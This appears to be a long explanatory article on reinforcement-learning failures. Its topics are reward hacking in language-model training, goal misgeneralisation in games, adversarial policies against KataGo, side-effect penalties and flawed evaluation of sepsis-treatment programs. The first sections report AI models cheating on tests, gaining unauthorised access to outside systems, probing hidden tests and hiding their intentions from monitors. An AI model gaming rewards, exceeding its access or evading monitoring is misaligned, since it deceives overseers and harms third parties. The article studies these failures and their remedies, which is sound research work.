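Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence that cheating in training can lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere, because the model behaved so differently before and after the training. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because all 80 environments were exploitable, whereas Anthropic had flagged only slightly more than a tenth of its production environments. The tests were also simulations, and a model may behave differently when its actions have real effects.

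In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rogero writes that the models were apparently trying to cheat on their tests. Reward hacking in training may have contributed, but Anthropic doesn't believe it was the only cause of this incident or of similar ones involving its own models.

Anthropic later assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Misconfigured test environments had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their tasks. It looked for the cause of this biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single one. Such reasoning appeared in some training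 transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it.

### Repairing tasks and checks

If a task is impossible to solve honestly, every reward goes to an exploit, however rare the exploit is. Anthropic found that environments that were open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contributed disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. A designer can catch many impossible tasks by running a known solution through the check before training starts. But a task with a known solution may still be too hard for the current model to solve, which has the same effect. Choosing tasks that the model sometimes solves therefore helps to limit cheating and makes training more efficient. How much this would achieve by itself is unclear, because Anthropic changed many things at once.

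Better checks have stronger support from controlled experiments. A verifier that renamed the trains made listing them useless, and the model trained with it didn't develop the shortcut. For code, a designer can add hidden tests with different inputs, which would catch the sorting program that stores three outputs.

Hidden tests can help without catching every exploit. If they catch nine out of ten exploits in the earlier example, exploits succeed in 0.5% of attempts, compared with 2% for honest solutions. The exploits' share of rewarded attempts then falls from 71% to 20%. In the three-number policy, that share is low enough for exploits to fade away, but Moya and colleagues' simulation shows that exploits can still grow from a minority.

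Closing one loophole can lead a model to look for another. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked some ways of using the code-hosting site GitHub, models tried to get round the block with other commands. Models may also uncover hidden tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests for a task.

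Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably prevent it. In Roth and colleagues' games, forbidding exploits reduced their use in all five models tested but didn't eliminate it. In an earlier test by METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered this to 70%, but asking the model to use only methods the designer likely intended raised it to 95%.

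### Reviewing what the model did

Moya and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from rewards alone whether a model is cheating. Two training runs could use the same model and verifier, with every accepted answer correct in one run and some accepted answers wrong in the other. If the verifier gives the same rewards in both, the training produces the same records, so no analysis of the verdicts alone can tell the runs apart. Someone or something with separate knowledge of the task has to examine the answers.

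They tested a method that *audits* accepted answers, establishing whether each one is really correct, and adds a push away from the exploits it finds. Before adding this push, the method removes any part of it that would change how fast the acceptance rate is rising. Every accepted answer is either correct or an exploit, so if acceptance keeps rising at the same rate, fewer exploits must mean more correct answers. On the task with the misleading hints, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter, compared with 2.2% without audits.

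Those audits never made mistakes, and the task had one simple exploit. Real reviewers do much worse. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) asked language models to find reward hacking in 517 synthetic transcripts of programming work, 249 of which contained none. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are macro F1 scores, which penalise both missed exploits and false alarms. Tossing a coin would score about 50% if half the transcripts contained exploits.

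Models were worst at spotting exploits that depended on the meaning of the task, while human reviewers were good at spotting these too. This suggests using people for the difficult cases, although Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings. Comparing transcripts is fairly easy to add to GRPO, which already collects several attempts at each task.

The model's written reasoning can make review much easier. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman (2026) in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification. But reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested a new monitor on its own incidents and found that it would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as only a simulation.

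A designer might penalise any attempt whose reasoning mentions an exploit. Suppose four-fifths of the exploits in the earlier example come with an openly stated plan. The penalty removes the reward from these, but an exploit without a stated plan still earns 1, so training can lower the penalty by changing what the model writes instead of what it does. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed this effect. According to Rogero, putting the monitor's verdict into the reward can lead a model to hide its intentions in its reasoning while continuing to cheat.

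For this reason, Anthropic tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning, but it discovered in spring 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. After the summer's incidents, it added a monitor for attempts to escape from training environments, and says it adjusted the monitor to avoid encouraging models to evade it. But if a monitor detects an exploit and doesn't penalise it, the exploit will keep earning rewards until someone fixes the environment.

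### Undoing or containing the damage

Fixing an environment stops it from rewarding an exploit, but the model may already have learned the habit. The company can then go back to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training. When Anthropic noticed the notes to the reviewer, it returned Mythos Preview to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training. It lost three days of training by doing this.

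The method makes sense because the restored model has never learned the habit, but Anthropic didn't report a comparison with continuing to train the existing model in the repaired environments. The method also depends on catching the habit early. Anthropic didn't notice reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, until late in that model's training, when going back would have meant discarding much more work.

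*Inoculation prompting* means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. Using it then counts as following instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to cheat. Anthropic reports that when it trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for cheating, the model didn't learn to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues also had some success with the method during reinforcement learning. Rogero describes it as more successful than training on human feedback at preventing cheating from spreading to other behaviour.

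The method doesn't make the reward more accurate. If permission to cheat makes the exploit more common during training, fewer of the rewarded attempts will be honest solutions, and the model may learn less about the task. Researchers also don't fully understand why the method works. In a 2026 paper cited by Rogero, Dubiński and colleagues warn that common remedies can hide misaligned behaviour until a particular context triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting only alongside other defences.

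## When a system that wins has learned the wrong thing

A program can learn the wrong thing even if its verifier never makes a mistake. Designers usually judge a trained program by its win rate, which is an average over the situations that came up in testing:

average win rate = Σ (share of episodes in situation i) × (win rate in situation i)

A program that wins almost every test episode can still have a serious fault. If a situation never comes up, the program's play there has no effect on its win rate. If the situation comes up once in 100,000 episodes, losing every time it does lowers the win rate by only 0.001 percentage points. The win rate also leaves out any damage the program does on the way to winning, because each episode counts only as a win or a loss.

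### The coin that never moved

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train a program on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The program learned to reach the coin reliably. When they put the coin in random places, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

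The reward was correct throughout. On every training level, reaching the end and reaching the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a program keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found several kinds of substitute goal. They expect programs to pick up substitutes that are easier to recognise than the real goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

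| Game | In training | In the test | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line to reach | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

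In the last game, only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. But in the test, half of the keys were useless.

The policy and the value function can learn different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the value function gave high values to positions at the end of the level, with the highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues let the player pass through that wall, the policy kept going right in all 114 episodes in which the player reached it. A designer who used the value function to identify the policy's goal would have got the wrong answer.

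### Varying the training levels

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the program much better at going for the coin, and more variety helped further. Suppose a program that always runs to the end picks up a misplaced coin by accident half the time. If 2% of levels have a misplaced coin, it collects the coin on 99% of levels, while a program that looks for the coin collects it on 100%. A small difference of this kind was enough to change what the program learned, though someone comparing the two scores might not think it worth investigating.

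In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment. Their program learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level. The cheese maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the program still relied on the cheese's location until the region was quite large. A designer therefore can't know in advance how much variety will be enough.

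*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a way to choose training levels automatically. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the program actually gets. A program that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. Favouring high-regret levels therefore gives the program more practice where the two goals differ. In one experiment, some mazes had the cheese a limited distance from the corner. The method increased the share of these mazes in training, which in some cases reduced goal misgeneralisation. But it can only choose from levels that the designer's software can produce, so it wouldn't help if the software always put the cheese in the corner.

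Training can also lack variety in the other players. Shah and colleagues describe a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the program followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its input included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop, but it had never needed to use that information to stop following a partner.

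By contrast, when Shah and colleagues turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck. That failure did much less harm because the program had lost the skills it needed to reach the wrong spheres.

### Testing in changed surroundings

Goal misgeneralisation typically appears as skilled behaviour aimed at the wrong goal. To find it, a tester has to separate things that always went together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level. Testing on more levels with the coin at the end would only confirm the high win rate.

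Even a test with moved coins needs a comparison, because a program can touch the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a program trained in the usual way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline program got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for coins. Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to measure how often a player that ignores it would touch it by accident. Their program missed the visible coin slightly less often than expected from this baseline, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

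They also proposed a formal way to distinguish a program with the wrong goal from one that has lost its skills. The method calculates how probable the program's path would be if the program were heading for a particular square, and if it were following fixed reactions to its immediate surroundings. On example paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour when the path led to the goal's old position, and 6.7% when the path began with random wandering. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

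The change in surroundings can be just a longer episode. Shah and colleagues trained a program in 25-step episodes on a grid with apples, monsters and shields. Apples earned a reward, while shields only gave protection. Monsters were almost always present during those 25 steps, so the program concentrated on shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting too many shields after the monsters had gone, so it collected fewer apples. Training with 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

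Knowing what to change is hard because any feature that stayed constant in training could matter, and nobody can list them all. It is also unclear how common the problem is, since researchers designed many of these examples to produce it.

### Beating KataGo with bad moves

Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they trained other programs, called *adversaries*, to beat it.

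Each adversary started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with an early version and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. Under the computer rules used in these games, empty territory counts for a player only if it has no enemy stones in it. The adversary secures one corner and leaves some stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. Two human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them before counting. KataGo passes while the stones are still on the board, the adversary passes as well, and KataGo gets no points for the larger area. KataGo had trained under these rules, so passing was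 a real mistake and not the result of unfamiliar scoring.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired version, found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before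 the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 50 | 72% |

These games were against KataGo without the passing rule, so that repair did not cause the weakness. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

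Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary was still a weak Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public server and lost to one of the researchers, a Go novice. KataGo easily beats people who can beat the adversary, yet it loses to the adversary, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

People can use the trick too. Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on the same server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a win impossible.

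### Why self-play missed it

An idealised form of self-play would eventually find a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice a program trains only on the positions it reaches against copies of itself. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that playing a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning discourages exploration. Only the results of games can correct a wrong estimate. If KataGo overestimates the safety of a ring of stones, its copy makes the same mistake and has little reason to attack the ring, so self-play is unlikely to produce the games that would correct it.

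Ordinary testing would probably miss the weakness for the same reason. If a dangerous ring appears in one game in 100,000 between normal opponents, someone who plays 10,000 test games has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. But an opponent that aims for rings can produce one in almost every game, so a fault that barely affects the average result becomes a near-certain loss. The right test is therefore an opponent trained to beat the finished program. Wang and colleagues note that enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

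### Three attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where this kind of encirclement was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 simulations per move.

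Tseng and colleagues tested whether more of this practice would help, along with two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Giving away stones | 512 simulations | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
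| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Encirclement of a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement, final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of network | Encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

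By late 2023, practice positions made up a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's self-play games. KataGo remained vulnerable to slightly different rings and to a new attack, in which it needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't capture one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. In February 2024, the developer added examples of both attacks to the training. The May 2024 version still lost more than half its games to an adversary that made a larger ring.

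The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat the earlier adversaries nearly every time if it used some search. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of games when KataGo searched only briefly. The defence did provide some protection, since this adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched more deeply. The adversary from the final round did much better against deep search, though it had used more computing.

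For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A convolutional network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might assess whether a group is safe using a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top human players, but it was still vulnerable to encirclement. This makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause and leaves self-play as a leading possible cause, although the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally.

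All three defences made attacks harder. Defending against an adversary that never changed was also easy, so a program that beats every known attack may have learned to counter only those attacks. Testing a defence properly requires training a new adversary after the defence is in place.

That means repair takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with methods that train against a population of different strategies, or that aim more directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit.

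### Damage that costs nothing

A program can also do its task correctly, in familiar surroundings, and still cause damage. Suppose a robot has to cross a room divided into three rows of five squares. It starts at the left end of the middle row, its target is at the right end, and a vase stands on the square halfway between them. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while going around it takes six. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and no other reward.

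| Route | Win rate | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0.9 | With γ = 0.9 and a side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 100% | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Around the vase | 100% | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Without discounting, both routes earn the robot the same reward, but with discounting, the route that breaks the vase earns more. The harm is a *side effect*. It differs from reward hacking because the robot does the task it was meant to do. It would happen even if the robot had trained in this exact room.

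The designer could penalise the robot for breaking a vase, but would then have to think of every other object it might damage. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more general penalty called *relative reachability*. In its simplest form, it measures the share of possible situations that the robot could have reached but no longer can.

In this room, a situation consists of the robot's square and the condition of the vase. There are 14 situations with the vase intact, because the robot can't stand on the vase's square without breaking it, and 15 with the vase broken. Once the vase breaks, the robot can no longer reach the 14 intact situations, which are 14/29 of the total, or about 48%. The penalty is this share multiplied by a strength β, and it is subtracted from the reward on arrival. With β = 1, the direct route's return falls to 0.729 × (1 − 0.483), or about 0.38. Going around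 is the better choice whenever β is above about 0.39.

The designer has to choose what to compare the current situation with, which is difficult. If the designer uses the situation at the start, the robot is also penalised for changes that other people make. For example, if someone in the room eats their lunch, the robot can no longer reach any situation in which the lunch is uneaten, so it could avoid a penalty by stopping them from eating. Comparing with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, because the person would have eaten lunch anyway. But it requires predicting how the world would have developed without the robot, which is hard outside a simple simulation. The penalty also treats every lost situation as equally important unless the designer adds weights.

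### Measuring what the reward leaves out

Even without a good penalty, a tester can measure side effects separately from the reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* by adapting a set of small grid tests for language models. In some of these tests, the model receives one reward while the researchers keep a hidden score that better reflects what they want. In one test, based on Sokoban, the model has to get past a box to reach a goal, and the hidden score drops if it pushes the box to a place where it is hard to move back.

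| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

Both measures have a maximum of about 45. Two of the four models came close to it on the visible reward, but all four lost points on the hidden score. The experiment can't show why, because the instructions didn't explain the goal or the rewards. A model may have lacked the information that moving the box mattered.

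Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward in other grid tests. This raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes made it worse.

A good hidden score can mislead too. In a test of whether a model would avoid being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had walked into the shutdown square because it mistook the square for an object to collect. Testers therefore need to look at some of the episodes as well as the scores.

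A hidden score covers only the damage its designer thought of. In a simulator, a tester can check more broadly by running the same episode twice, once with the robot active and once with it switched off, and listing everything that differs at the end. For the robot in the room, the list would include the broken vase even if nobody had thought to measure it. A person would still have to decide which differences matter.

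## Treatment decisions learned from patient survival

A tester can rerun a simulated episode with one decision changed, but nobody can do this with a patient. A doctor who gives a drug finds out whether the patient survived, but not what would have happened without the drug. A program that learns treatment from survival has to estimate this missing result from other patients, and most arguments about such programs concern how accurate these estimates are.

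Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) cites World Health Organization figures of 11 million sepsis deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, which doctors can raise with fluids given through a drip or with *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about the right balance.

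### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that recommends doses of both treatments. The team developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 others.

They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. Each step contained 48 items, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and a clustering algorithm sorted similar steps into 750 groups, which served as the states. The program could choose among five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor, including none, for 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if not, and 0 at every earlier step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final result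 counted almost fully even for early decisions.

The researchers then counted how often each action in each state led to every other state. For example, if 40 patients in one state received a certain dose and 10 of them moved to a particular new state, the chance of that move was 25%. They left out any move that occurred fewer than five times. The table served as a simple simulator. They then used *policy iteration*, which calculated the value of every state under a starting policy, switched each state to the action with the highest expected value, and repeated both steps until nothing changed.

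On the test hospitals' records, the estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the program's. Ignoring discounting, a value V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, so 84.5 implies that about 8% of patients would die. In the records, 16.4% died in hospital. The program recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

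A treatment that halved deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary. The same paper notes that all attempts to develop new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed. Komorowski and colleagues did say that the program needed clinical trials, because their figures were estimates from past records.

### Learning without trial and error

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, about 2,600 times the number of admissions in the Boston data, and it could correct its mistakes by playing them out. Medical records cover only the treatments that doctors chose, and a program can't test a promising alternative on patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) identifies this lack of exploration as the main difference between learning from records and learning in a simulator.

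Mistakes can therefore remain, and the search for the best treatment tends to select them. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations. The training data had roughly ten examples of each on average, and far fewer of the unusual ones. Suppose ten treatments are equally good, 20% of patients die whichever they receive, and there are five records of each treatment. There is a 98% chance that at least one treatment has no deaths in its five records. A program that relies on these figures will choose that treatment and predict that every patient will survive.

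Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this kind of optimism in a similar program trained on records from the same hospital. With their discount factor, a value of about 50 meant that every patient survived a stay of average length. The simulator estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays. Their paper came out a few months before the AI Clinician and shares three authors with it, so the AI Clinician team knew about these difficulties.

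### Why treatment can look harmful

Sicker patients receive more treatment and are also more likely to die, so the severity of illness is a *confounder*, something that affects both the treatment and the result. In the following invented example, the treatment reduces deaths among both mildly and severely ill patients.

| | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
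|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 4% | 700 | 5% |
| Severely ill | 180 | 40% | 20 | 60% |
| All | 280 | 27% | 720 | 7% |

A program that couldn't tell mild from severe illness would learn that treatment quadruples the risk of death. Comparing equally ill patients solves the problem here, but it requires a record of how ill they were. A doctor may also respond to things that nobody entered in the database, such as a patient's colour or a nurse's concern. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder, so somebody who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

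The researchers' own programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There was little evidence about leaving them untreated, so a program could rate that option above treatments with known poor results. Another program could choose only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it recommended this noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess recommendations disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its choices.

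Confounding may also have affected a program for steroids, which doctors tend to reserve for patients with more severe sepsis. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues trained the program on 3,051 admissions in Amsterdam, with a reward based on survival in intensive care (*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, 2023). In the test data, it recommended withholding steroids on 62% of patient-days, while doctors had withheld them on 52%. The researchers expected confounding to bias the program towards no treatment. Withholding steroids more often might still be right, but the records aren't enough to tell whether it is or whether the difference comes from this bias.

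A small change in how researchers group patients can alter which treatments a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The policies learned from the later groupings agreed with the original policy on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, they agreed on 14%. Two policies that picked at random from 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time.

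### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Estimating how well a policy would do from decisions that someone else made is called *off-policy evaluation*. A common method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Suppose the policy recommends a drug that doctors gave to a quarter of similar patients. Each patient who received it gets a weight of 4, because the policy would have given it to four times as many. For a series of decisions, the weights multiply:

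w = [π(a₁|s₁)/d(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/d(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π is the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment the patient received, and d is the doctors' probability of choosing it. The estimated value is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is each patient's result. If the records include every confounder and the doctors' probabilities are right, this estimate is correct on average.

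Very few patients may have received all the treatments the policy recommends. If the policy recommends only one treatment at each decision, a single disagreement makes a patient's weight zero. Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, and each patient needs 15 decisions. On average, only one patient in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, will match the policy throughout. A cohort of 17,000 has about a 60% chance of containing no match. If one patient does match and survives, that patient has a weight of 32,768, and the policy's estimated value is about 193, although the highest possible value is 100.

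| Doctors choose the recommended treatment | Patients who match on all 15 decisions | Expected matches among 17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.003% | 0.5 |
| 70% of the time | 0.5% | 81 |
| 80% of the time | 3.5% | 598 |
| 90% of the time | 21% | 3,500 |

The AI Clinician's designers used *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients and so keeps the estimate between −100 and 100. But if only one patient matches, the estimate is 100 if that patient lived and −100 if that patient died, regardless of what would have happened to the others.

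The designers also softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it chose the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24. This gave every patient some weight, but a single departure from the recommendation cut a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 where doctors were equally likely to choose either treatment. The evaluation could therefore still depend mostly on a few patients.

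Gottesman and colleagues found that, of 3,855 patients in their test data, on average only 25 had treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. These patients weren't typical, as they stayed for an average of 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. If two of 25 patients died, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate would run from about 1% to 26%. The policy could then be much better than the doctors', whose patients had a 21% death rate, or it could be worse. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

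The same method can make withholding treatment look effective. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, it scored higher than both the doctors' policy and the learned one under one version of the method. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were those whose doctors had thought they needed neither treatment, and these patients were healthier to begin with.

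They recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors already do. This makes the estimate more reliable but limits how much the policy can improve on current practice. A program can identify the best of the treatments doctors have tried, but the records contain almost no evidence about treatments nobody used.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

A policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most versions of the AI Clinician's evaluation. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that something was wrong. They couldn't get the program's code at the time, so they rebuilt the method from its description, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors.

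Jeter and colleagues' version had a high estimated value, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They partly blamed the evaluation method, which gives almost no weight to a patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation. A program can therefore avoid a lower score for the deaths of very sick patients by recommending something their doctors didn't do.

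They also criticised the four-hour steps. Within a single step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a dose of vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their program was "nowhere near ready" to be used as a medical device. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different program on a narrower group of patients and had drawn conclusions from a single example. They wrote that the no-drug policy scored well because its evaluation counted only the healthiest patients, and that this couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor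 than doctors gave. They accepted that the program's four-hour time steps were coarse.

The reply is convincing about the rebuilt program. Jeter and colleagues showed that this kind of method can produce dangerous advice, but not that the AI Clinician itself would have left their patient untreated. The reply is less convincing about the claimed benefit, because Komorowski and colleagues agree that little can be inferred where a policy and the doctors differ, and the program could save lives only in those cases.

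They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. This rules out treatments that doctors almost never gave in those states, but 5% is still a low threshold. If doctors choose the recommended treatment 5% of the time, only one patient in 400 will have received it at both of two decisions. In the other 237 states, 5% of patients or fewer had received the recommended treatment.

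Another check compared the simulator's predicted death rate, 22.47%, with the actual rate of 22.5%. The simulated patients in this test received the doctors' treatment, so the close match can't show that the simulator is accurate for treatments the doctors seldom chose.

The remaining evidence is that patients did best when their doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that such a pattern can be misleading. They plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, for random recommendations and for a policy of no treatment. All three graphs had the same U shape, with the lowest death rate where the gap was zero, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses patients received, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had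 received a lot of treatment, and such patients were sicker.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their graph. It averaged the gaps over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less counted as having followed the advice.

### Rewards before the final result

Jeter and colleagues also objected to rewarding only survival, because the program then gets no direct feedback on whether a drug restored the patient's blood pressure. Yu and Huang describe programs that use intermediate rewards, a form of reward shaping. These rewards penalise a high or rising organ-failure score or lactate level. Lactate is a chemical that tends to build up when tissues lack oxygen.

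A program may improve the measurements without saving the patient. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. They chose survival as the reward because it is what matters to patients. Yu and Huang make a similar point about their intermediate rewards and try to compensate by adding measurements that predict death in the data.

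Another approach, which Peng and colleagues used for sepsis in 2018, is to reward a fall in the estimated risk of death. If the estimate is p before a step and p′ after it, the reward is

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p′/(1 − p′)]

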